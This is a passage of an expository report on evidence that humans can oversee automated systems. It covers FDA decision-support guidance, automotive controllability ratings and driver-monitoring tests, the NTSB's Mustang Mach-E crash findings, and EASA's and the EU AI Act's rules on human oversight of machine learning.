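Some decision-support software is outside this system because it does not meet the legal definition of a medical device. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this boundary. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency removed a discussion of automation bias and of how urgently a clinician must decide, both of which could previously have counted against an exemption. Clinicians can be just as prone to automation bias when they use exempt software, but its developer does not have to send the FDA any evidence about that bias, so a hospital that buys the software may have to do the user test itself.

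The FDA has only begun to consider what evidence it wants for generative AI, which can give varied answers to open-ended questions. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed scheme that rates risk by what the device does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. Testing would start with benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions.

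Under the proposal, the FDA would treat a device that works under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts entirely by itself. This distinction is similar to operator credit in aviation, and it requires evidence that the clinician can catch the device's mistakes. Some of the suggested forms of clinical confirmation could provide that evidence, such as a prospective study in which clinicians use the device with patients. In a shadow deployment, another suggested form, the software runs alongside normal care but clinicians do not act on its answers, so the results can show how often it is wrong but not how often a supervising clinician would notice.

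## Testing drivers' control of automated cars

Car makers can assume much less about drivers than aircraft makers can about pilots. Pilots train on a particular type of aircraft and return for regular checks, whereas a driver may have passed a test thirty years ago and can be on a motorway ten minutes after collecting a hire car with automated steering. The car industry still counts drivers' ability to correct the machine's failures when it assesses safety, and it has a published scale for how much that ability counts.

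### How controllability sets the integrity level

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. Engineers combine each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result in three ways, using classes that Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists:

- *Severity* is how serious the injuries could be, from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
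- *Exposure* is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability).
- *Controllability* is how likely the driver or another person is to avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer if none of them is zero. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only the maker's ordinary quality management.

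Suppose a lane-centring system, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, suddenly turns the wheel towards the next lane at 120 km/h. A collision could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so the exposure is E4. The integrity level then depends only on what the engineers expect drivers to do.

| Controllability | People who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level | Limit on dangerous random hardware failures, per hour |
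|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D | 10⁻⁸ |
| C2 | At least 90% | C | 10⁻⁷ |
| C1 | At least 99% | B | 10⁻⁷ (recommended) |

For software at level D, the standard highly recommends MC/DC, the test coverage that aviation requires for its most critical software. At levels B and C, it highly recommends only branch coverage, which is simpler and requires testing both outcomes of each decision.

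The difference between C3 and C2 reflects how much credit the driver gets for preventing an accident. At level D, the driver gets none, and the hardware may fail dangerously once in 100 million hours. At level C, it may fail ten times as often, but at least nine drivers in ten should cope, so the rate of uncorrected failures stays about the same. The FAA, by contrast, gives a pilot's response either full credit or none. The car standard's partial credit is easier to challenge because it rests on a percentage that can be tested.

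Engineers often choose the controllability class by judgement. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% definition of C2 but notes that the ratings still require many assumptions, even with the standard's examples. Under the standard's guidance, engineers assume that the driver is fit to drive, holds a licence and takes due care, but they must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

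That assumption doesn't fit automated steering well. A driver who is already holding the wheel may easily resist a sudden turn, while one who has spent an hour with their hands in their lap has to find the wheel first. The same fault could be C2 in the first case and C3 in the second. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has published a study that applies the standard's early stages to a generic lane-centring system. Assessors can compare a maker's own analysis with this public example.

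### Twenty drivers out of twenty

The car industry's best-known method for testing a controllability rating comes from the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), which covers advanced driver assistance systems. RESPONSE 3, a European industry project partly funded by the European Commission, produced the code. In the test, 20 drivers face the same fault in a simulator or on a test track, and all 20 must cope. Under the guidance in ISO 26262, a pass counts as support for a C2 rating.

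For the lane-centring fault, the engineers might define success as staying out of the next lane. The participants would be ordinary drivers who, like the pilots in a flight-deck trial, do not know what is about to happen. Each would take part only once and drive for a while with the system working properly before an engineer triggered the fault.

If all twenty drivers succeed, the formula from the medical-device tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives 95% confidence that the success rate is at least about 86%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Showing a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers, all succeeding, and 99% would take 299.

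The test therefore falls slightly short of the C2 definition. If 14% of drivers fail instead of 10%, uncorrected failures rise by 40%, which is small compared with the tenfold steps between classes. Using the same 20 drivers to support C1 would leave a much larger gap, because the true proportion who fail could be 14 times the assumed 1%. Hardly any maker will test 299 drivers on one fault, so a C1 rating usually depends on expert judgement.

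A design that 95% of drivers can handle will miss the required perfect score 64% of the time, which gives its maker a strong reason to test again. If only 90% can handle it, a single test has a 12% chance of a perfect score, but five tests of the unchanged design have a 48% chance of at least one. Whoever judges the evidence therefore needs to know how many tests the maker ran and what it changed between them.

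The industry later wrote a second code for more automated cars, EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). It came out of L3Pilot, a research project in which more than 750 users tried 70 vehicles in seven countries. Any controllability test would need far fewer people, but L3Pilot's results cannot simply replace one, because every driver in such a test must face the same fault.

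### Hazards without a fault

A car can also be dangerous when every part is working as its designers intended. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives an example. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down behind other traffic. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, it did not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

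Ford made this choice because at long range the sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing could cause a rear-end crash. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who approached a broken-down car at 75 mph might therefore expect the Ford to slow down. ISO 26262 would be of little help here, because nothing had malfunctioned.

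ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this kind of hazard. Engineers look for limits in what the car can sense or work out, then for *triggering conditions* that make those limits dangerous. For the Ford, a triggering condition might be a van that changes lanes at the last moment and reveals a stopped car. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages because the system seems to be managing well.

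The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can reduce a known hazard by improving a sensor, restricting where the system works, or warning the driver earlier. They look for unknown hazards by running varied tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The manufacturer must then argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion it has set and justified. This argument is necessarily weaker than a calculation from the failure rates of parts, because engineers can't count the hazardous scenarios they haven't identified.

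This analysis also considers severity and controllability, but it does not use them to assign an integrity level. If the engineers assume that the driver will brake for the stopped car, that assumption needs the same kind of test as the driver's response to a steering fault. The test is harder to design because the car continues at the same speed, with no jolt or alarm to warn the driver.

### What the UN regulations require of the driver

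In Europe, Japan and many other places, authorities approve cars under regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Two of these regulations cover drivers in very different roles.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems that let drivers stop watching the road in certain motorway conditions. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and an amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The car must return control to the driver when it approaches the limits of what it can do, so it must detect whether the driver is available.

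The driver counts as available only if they have met at least two separate criteria in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberately moving their head or body, or using the car's controls. Otherwise, the car gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a *transition demand*, a request to take over. The car also makes this demand if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt.

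The demand must intensify within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally a controlled stop. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

An inspector can check most of this with an instrumented car and one cooperative driver, who leaves the seat, closes their eyes or ignores the demand to take over. These tests provide good evidence that the car alerts the driver and stops if the driver does not respond. However, certification does not require testing a sample of ordinary drivers to show that ten seconds is enough to understand the traffic and drive safely. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds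 to resume control. The drivers were not required to hurry, so the slowest might have responded faster in an emergency, but the range shows that a single figure describes drivers poorly.

The regulation uses a numerical model of an attentive driver to assess the automated system. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver could avoid. The regulation sets no numerical standard for how well a distracted driver must take over from the system.

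UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. These are Level 2 on SAE International's single scale of driving automation. Because the driver must keep watching the road, detecting blinks is not enough to show that the driver is engaged. The car must monitor engagement and issue increasingly urgent requests if the driver disengages. At ordinary driving speeds, it must ask the driver to look back at the road after no more than five seconds of looking away. Later amendments added rules for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the car begins by itself.

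Makers must also avoid misleading drivers about what the system can do, and must report on its safety in use. These requirements are useful, but the engagement test again examines how the car reacts to a driver's behaviour. A car can give its warning on time even if many drivers ignore it or look up without taking anything in.

The newest UN rules cover systems that perform the entire driving task. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The new regulation is number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. UN procedure gives governments six months from notification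 to object to a new regulation, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026.

The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries that do not use the UN approval system, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises this text as requiring virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after the cars go on sale.

When no driver supervises the car, much of the evidence about human control becomes unnecessary. But some systems will still ask a person to take over, and passengers may need to stop the car. Draft guidance on interpreting the rules covers how the system and its users interact, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it for further work at a UN session in September. Until the guidance is settled, manufacturers and authorities can disagree about how to show that a user can respond.

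### Euro NCAP's separate scores

The clearest published example of separate scores comes from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which tests and rates cars for buyers. In 2020 it graded the assisted-driving systems of ten cars. One score, for *vehicle assistance*, measured how well the car controlled its speed and steering, for example when approaching slower traffic or following a bend. Another, for *driver engagement*, covered how the maker described the system, how clearly the car showed the system's status, how it monitored the driver, and whether the driver could steer along with the system.

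Each score was out of 100, and Euro NCAP took the lower of the two as the car's *assistance competence*. It then added as many as 100 points for *safety backup*, which covered the car's response to a system failure, an unresponsive driver or an imminent collision.

The Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for vehicle assistance but only 36 for driver engagement, so its assistance competence score was 36. Another 95 points for safety backup brought its total to 131 out of 200, and it received the third of four grades, "Moderate".

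If Euro NCAP had averaged 87 and 36, the total would have been about 157 and the grade higher. Under the actual rule, even perfect steering and speed control would have left the total at 131, so Tesla could gain assistance points only by improving driver engagement. This incentive is sensible because, on Bainbridge's argument, better steering may encourage a driver to stop paying attention. The rule also penalises a car whose maker monitors the driver closely but provides poor assistance. That makes sense for a grade meant to help people choose an assistance system, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know only which car was safest.

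For the driver-engagement score, Euro NCAP's testers examined the car, its manual and its advertising, and checked features that should help a driver stay engaged. They did not test drivers, for example by counting how many Tesla owners braked for a stopped car. The 36 is therefore Euro NCAP's poor rating of how well the design supports engagement, not the percentage of drivers who were engaged.

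Euro NCAP has since revised the scheme. Its October 2025 protocols test driver engagement and vehicle assistance separately, under the heading "Safe Driving". According to the NTSB, the engagement tests require a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds. They also cover repeated short glances that add up to ten seconds away from the road within 30 seconds, a count that resets when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The car must also detect phone use, including when the phone is held at the top of the steering wheel.

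The current assistance tests include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h with adaptive cruise control on. Scores from these tests cannot be compared with 2020 grades because the tests are different.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates partial driving automation only on the safeguards that help keep a driver involved. It published its first ratings in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

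The rating covers driver monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures, lane changes, restarting after a stop, shared steering, and whether the driver can use the automation with important safety features turned off. A car should give both a visible and an audible warning, or a similar combination, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. By 20 seconds it should add a third kind of alert or begin to slow down, and by 35 seconds it should begin to slow down in any case.

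IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes the test methods. A staff member covers the driver-facing camera, drapes cheesecloth over their face, or looks down at the centre of the steering wheel without moving their head. In another test, the driver holds a foam block the size of a smartphone. Engineers run nearly every test three times, in daylight and good weather, and use video to time the car's response. When the driver has to look away from the road, a colleague in the passenger seat watches the traffic.

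These methods are easy to repeat and allow fair comparisons between cars. But the test driver pretends to be inattentive while a colleague keeps the car safe, so the results provide no evidence about whether a distracted person could recover from a mistake by the automation.

Ford's results show why the overall grade should be reported with its category ratings. The Mustang Mach-E rated poor overall, but its systems met every requirement for attention reminders and came very close to meeting all those for driver monitoring. Their main weakness in monitoring was failing to detect when the driver's hands were busy with another task. NTSB later said IIHS had rated Ford's system favourably compared with others, which fits the results in these two categories better than the overall grade.

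The 2024 grades apply to particular models and software versions, and IIHS expected some makers to improve their systems with software updates. A poor safeguard rating did not disqualify a car from a general safety award two years later. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) explains that the basic award for 2026 models depended on crash tests, headlights and the car's ability to avoid pedestrians.

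Euro NCAP and IIHS rate cars for consumers and have no power to approve a car or keep it off the road. Their ratings can still influence makers, because buyers and newspapers notice a bad result. In the United States, makers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and when NTSB reported in March 2026, no federal performance standard covered driver monitoring with partial automation. For US buyers, a consumer rating may be the only independent published test of these safeguards.

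### Two drivers who seemed to be watching the road

The NTSB's investigation of two nighttime crashes in early 2024 makes it possible to compare driver-monitoring results with what drivers did in an emergency. In each crash, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. The cars hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered before impact.

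BlueCruise used a camera on the steering column to track the driver's gaze and head position. It gave its first alert if the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, during which a car at 75 mph travels about 170 metres. But the timer reset whenever the system detected a look at the road, even one as short as 0.2 seconds.

In San Antonio, the driver was probably looking at the navigation display. During the last five seconds he alternated between the screen, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and the road, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds at a time. NTSB judged his three glances at the road, one second in total, too short for him to recognise the danger. The system recorded him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

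The system warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each time, he evidently looked up long enough to stop the alerts but did not resume supervising the car properly. The NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. Euro NCAP's current test would require a warning after he had looked away for a total of ten seconds, unless he had looked at the road for two continuous seconds in between.

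The IIHS tests would not have revealed this problem, because their test driver looks away continuously. Ford's system handled that behaviour well. A driver who glances up every second or two can be just as unprepared to brake, but never reaches the five-second limit.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. Data from the last five seconds recorded the driver looking at the windscreen. An image from two seconds before impact showed her facing forward with her eyes open and a rectangular object in her left hand, probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

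Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held between the wheel and the windscreen. The system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera faced the driver and could not see the phone, so a person reading a message looked the same as one watching the road. In this case, IIHS had found a closely related problem when Ford's system did not react to the foam block in the institute's tests.

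The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. She was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Ford designed the monitor to detect only distraction, so even a perfect measurement of her gaze would not have shown whether she was fit to take over. The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation.

A sober driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In a test-track study that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, drivers supervised a very reliable assistance system for about half an hour before it failed to avoid an obstacle. Of the 76 participants, 21 crashed, even though they were looking at the obstacle and many had their hands on the wheel. Some had expected the car to avoid it. Gaze monitoring can therefore provide evidence that a driver could notice a hazard, but not that the driver understands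 that they need to intervene.

Two crashes cannot show how often BlueCruise's monitor was wrong or how many other crashes its alerts prevented, and investigators see only the cases that ended badly. But the San Antonio data prove that a car can record a driver as attentive when he is unable to respond, and the phone test reproduced a second way this can happen.

Published tests of the Mach-E's automatic emergency braking had also left a gap. The car did well in them, but the fastest test with a stopped car ahead was at about 50 mph. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these, so avoiding a crash depended on the driver.

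NTSB recommended that Ford change the monitor to add up short distractions and to distinguish a phone from the road behind it. It also asked NHTSA to require comparable capabilities in all new cars with partial automation. Those changes would make the monitor better at detecting distraction. Testing how well an "attentive" rating predicts a driver's response would require presenting hazards to drivers while the monitor rates them attentive and counting how many brake in time.

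## Testing human oversight of systems that use machine learning

Engineers usually write down what an autopilot or a pump should do and then check that it does so. With machine learning, they instead give a program many examples and let it adjust itself until its outputs are good enough. Nobody writes a rule that connects a given camera image with a decision, so engineers have no such rule to check the program against. Regulators have responded partly by requiring *human oversight*, in which a person monitors the system and can interpret, override or stop it. So far they have said much more about making oversight possible than about testing whether people can do it.

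The most detailed method comes from aviation. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) sets numbered objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them. The paper isn't binding, but EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products that existing rules don't cover adequately. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, has drawn on the same framework for its own special condition.

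### Recording who does what

An applicant starts by listing the people who will use the system, their responsibilities and their expected training. The applicant then describes their goals in using it and divides the work into tasks. The description must include situations in which the system performs badly.

In EASA's example, an aircraft is descending. The machine manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the attitude (the aircraft's angle in the air) and the trim, which holds that angle without constant pressure on the controls. The pilot leaves the throttles alone because EASA's method gives each task to either the person or the machine, not both at once.

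An *allocation scheme* covers every task the machine may ever hold, and an *allocation pattern* covers the tasks it holds at a given moment. Suppose the scheme in the descent example also lets the pilot hand over attitude and trim, but never the radio.

| Task | In the scheme? | Pattern during the descent | Pattern after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttles | Yes | Machine | Machine |
| Airbrakes | Yes | Machine | Machine |
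| Attitude | Yes | Pilot | Machine |
| Trim | Yes | Pilot | Machine |
| Radio | No | Pilot | Pilot |

This record helps in planning tests, because tasks that seem separate still affect each other. If the pilot raises the nose to level off while the machine leaves the airbrakes out, the aircraft slows down quickly. A tester would want to know whether pilots keep track of the airbrakes when the machine controls them. EASA also expects that users will mistakenly assume the machine is doing a task that the pattern assigns to them.

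The record also shows how much testing a flexible system could need. If each of four tasks can be assigned to either the pilot or the machine, there are 2⁴, or 16, possible patterns and 240 possible changes from one pattern to another. If the designers allow only three patterns, crews could try all six possible changes in a simulator.

### Seven grades of authority

The applicant also assigns the system an AI level, using a scale that EASA based on the stages of automation from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Issue 02 uses levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026) also lists a level 0 in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

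| Level | What the machine does | Example | User's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Background processing of sensor data | Not applicable |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | A display that detects nearby traffic | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Suggesting an airport for a diversion | Full |
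| 2A | Acts under the user's direction | Setting up the aircraft for landing | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | A virtual co-pilot | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the user can override it after an alert | Drones supervised by one person | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | A fully autonomous flight | None |

At level 2A, the designers fix the allocation patterns in advance, whereas at level 2B the pilot and machine can change the pattern during the flight.

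A system's level reflects the most it can do and never changes in operation, so a virtual co-pilot remains at level 2B even while it is only suggesting routes. An applicant who is unsure must choose the higher level. The level determines which of EASA's objectives apply, but an assessor needs the allocation pattern to know what the pilot is doing at a given moment.

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. "Full" authority at level 2A therefore means the pilot may intervene in anything the machine does. This authority is not evidence that the pilot would notice a bad decision or have time to correct it.

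### Evidence about the model

EASA calls the evidence about the machine *AI assurance*. Its main part is *learning assurance*, planned work to find and correct errors in how a program learns from data. Learning assurance replaces some of the software evidence aviation normally relies on. A single test can exercise every part of a neural network to some degree, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains, so the applicant would reach 100% coverage and learn almost nothing.

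The applicant first defines the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system should work. A system that finds runways with a camera might need to handle rain and dusk but not snow. Engineers then have to show that their data are accurate and cover the whole domain. They measure the model's performance on data it was not trained on, and check its *robustness*, meaning that small disturbances, such as dirt on the lens, do not change its outputs too much.

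EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data, which engineers call a generalisation bound. One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a model gets a share *e* of *n* independent test cases wrong, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than

*e* + √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*).

Suppose the runway model misses 1% of 10,000 test images. The margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true miss rate should be at most 2.2%. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images.

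The bound applies only if the test images resemble what the camera will see in service, and it limits only the average error rate. If 2% of the images show a runway in low sun and the model misses the runway in a fifth of those, the misses add 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. A pilot landing towards the setting sun would still face a one-in-five chance that the model misses the runway. An assessor should therefore ask for results under each important condition, and the pilot needs to know in which conditions the model performs poorly.

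EASA limits how much can depend on such evidence. It will initially accept machine learning based on labelled examples only in software or hardware below assurance levels A and B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. For learning from unlabelled data, it will accept only level D.

These limits make operator credit more valuable to an applicant. In the autothrottle example, the software was level C if the reviewers accepted credit for the pilots' response and level A if they refused it. If it used machine learning, EASA could accept it at level C but would refuse it at level A. The project could therefore depend on an assumption about how pilots respond, which the assessor should examine especially carefully.

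The FAA has relied on a similar argument in a much safer case. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Because the system only gives advice and a pilot always decides, it was treated as level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began the process by describing the network and its intended use, the training data, and the test results, all of which is evidence about the machine. Relying on such evidence is reasonable for cruising altitudes, because pilots have time to think and a poor suggestion will usually do little more than waste fuel. The same kind of evidence would be much weaker support for a system that advises whether to continue a landing.

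### Evidence about the user

EASA considers existing human-factors requirements such as CS 25.1302 enough for level 1A. It adds objectives on explanations starting at level 1B, and on working with the machine starting at level 2A. Air traffic control has a weaker starting point, because EASA found no existing requirement there to consider human factors when designing equipment.

Under Objective EXP-12, users must be able to use an explanation to judge whether the machine's decision is appropriate. A longer explanation may help them understand the decision but takes longer to absorb. EASA accepts that in an urgent situation an explanation may be useful only afterwards. An explanation read afterwards can help pilots learn how the system works, but it is not evidence that they would stop a wrong decision in time.

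An assessor could test EXP-12 by giving pilots a mix of good and bad recommendations. If 10 of 40 are wrong, a pilot who accepts everything will make the right choice 75% of the time without catching any errors, so the report should give pilots' accuracy separately for good and bad recommendations.

For alerts, EXP-19 requires the applicant to give users information about unsafe operating conditions so that they can take corrective action "in a timely manner". EXP-18 requires training on what to do when the system reports that it has left its operating domain or has low confidence in its output. For overrides, HF-04 requires the system to ask the user for a second check of any decision that needs one under the operator's procedures, and EASA's suggested method includes leaving enough time to intervene. None of these objectives includes a number of seconds or a method for setting one.

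Under objectives HF-31 to HF-33, which cover recovery, the system should diagnose a failure, propose a solution and help the user carry it out. This could save a busy crew time, but the diagnosis may come from the same system that has failed. Under EASA's guidance on abnormal situations, the system should also detect when it is working but producing inappropriate output. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong output may give no sign of the error. The assessor should therefore ask whether an independent monitor checks the output, and ensure that tests with users include failures the system does not detect.

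EASA also wants the system to monitor its user. Under HF-07, the system should detect poor decisions in urgent situations, perhaps partly from stress in the pilot's voice, and offer help. A pilot may then have to decide within seconds whether the system is right. Testing only cases in which it is right would not reveal the risk that a pilot abandons a good decision because of its advice.

HF-26 and HF-27 are the parts of Issue 02 that come closest to requiring evidence of human performance. For HF-26, EASA suggests "rigorous user testing" with a broad range of users to find errors that the design encourages. For HF-27, it suggests trials to show that the machine's representation of the situation matches the user's awareness. A tester could freeze the simulator, as in SAGAT, ask the pilot about the situation, and compare the answers with the machine's data. The tester should also compare both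 with the simulator's record, because the answers and the data could agree but both be wrong about whether the airbrakes are out.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA published the proposal NPA 2025-07, its first step towards binding rules, on 10 November 2025. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) announced it the next day. The proposal would turn the concept papers' approach into detailed specifications, with accepted means of compliance and guidance. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that it covers levels 1 and 2.

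In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that the proposal would limit how critical the first AI systems can be and would not allow them to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to update the model offline through a documented process. This makes oversight easier to test, because pilots in a trial and pilots in service can use the same version. However, pilots get used to a system's particular weaknesses, so an update that improves average accuracy could still justify another user trial.

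Organisations would also have to set measurable performance indicators and look for deviations while the system is in service. An airline's indicators could include how often crews override the system and whether they were right to. This would provide evidence about experienced users that a trial before approval can't.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. Applied strictly, this position would exclude level 2B and possibly some of level 2A. It would not solve the testing problem, because a pilot with sole authority can still approve a wrong recommendation.

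The comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 or 3A systems before 2035.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August, extending the concept paper to level 3. The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. At level 3, the user may be in another place or not present at all.

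*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, describes two new forms of oversight. In *remote oversight*, a person steps in only after an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent automatic system does the monitoring in place of a person. The two forms would need very different tests, though an applicant should confirm the details in EASA's own text.

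A test of remote oversight has to include a realistic number of machines. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, each drone raises two alerts an hour, and each alert takes two minutes to resolve. The person is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If alerts come at random, about two-thirds will arrive while the person is dealing with another, a problem that a trial with one drone would largely miss.

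When oversight is delegated to an automatic supervisor, the evidence for it belongs in the machine's file rather than the operator's. Engineers can run the supervisor through 12,000 simulated failures, which few manufacturers could do with crews. They would have to count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones, and show that the supervisor is independent of the system it oversees, since two models trained on similar images may both fail to recognise the same runway. Even excellent results would not be evidence of human control, because no person would be exercising it during the flight.

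### Article 14 and how it applies

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI across many industries and has its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and detect unexpected performance
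- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

This covers authority and awareness well, but time in less detail. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention built-in constraints that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help people decide when to intervene. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* points out that the recitals call for these only "where appropriate", which suggests that legislators did not mean to require them in every high-risk system.

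Article 15 of the Act requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions, but Article 14 does not require them to state how often people catch the system's errors. Article 9, on risk management, requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. A provider could include human intervention in those tests. Article 14 does not require this, but an assessor would have good reason to ask for it when the risk analysis relies on a person.

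Aviation companies will not have to apply Article 14 directly. Instead, Article 108 amended the EU's main aviation law so that authorities must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write certain aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Since EASA only has to take Article 14 into account, it may be able to accept delegated oversight even though the article refers to oversight by "natural persons". The Act affects cars in a similar way, through amended type-approval law.

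Article 14 applies directly to an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs approval from a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products). The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its usual assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the indirect route used for aviation, so manufacturers should confirm which route applies before they submit.

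An amendment to the EU AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the requirements for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Standards for control and oversight

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification for automated AI systems, uses *controllability* to mean that a person or another external agent can intervene in how the system works. In car safety, the word describes how likely people are to avoid harm after a failure. A car system with a reliable stop function could therefore have excellent controllability in the ISO/IEC sense and still be rated C3 because few drivers could use that function in time.

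The specification is most useful for treating a change of control as a process. The controller must be able to observe the system's state, and the system must be able to move from that state to a safe or desired one. The transfer takes time and other resources, and the system's behaviour may be uncertain until the transfer is complete. Engineers can measure much of this without a human participant, for example by timing how long the machine takes to release the airbrakes. The specification also covers ways to verify and validate controllability, but it sets no general pass rate for human operators.

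ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight. Such guidance makes recommendations, so a manufacturer could follow it without meeting any certification requirement.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. If the Commission cites a final standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a draft gives no such presumption. The standards were originally due in April 2025, and the delay was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk requirements. The draft framework for trustworthy AI, prEN 18229, covers human oversight, logging and transparency in one part and accuracy and robustness in another. That division may be convenient for the specialists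 who write each part, but it also makes it easier for a provider to produce two sets of evidence without connecting them.

### What an assessor can measure

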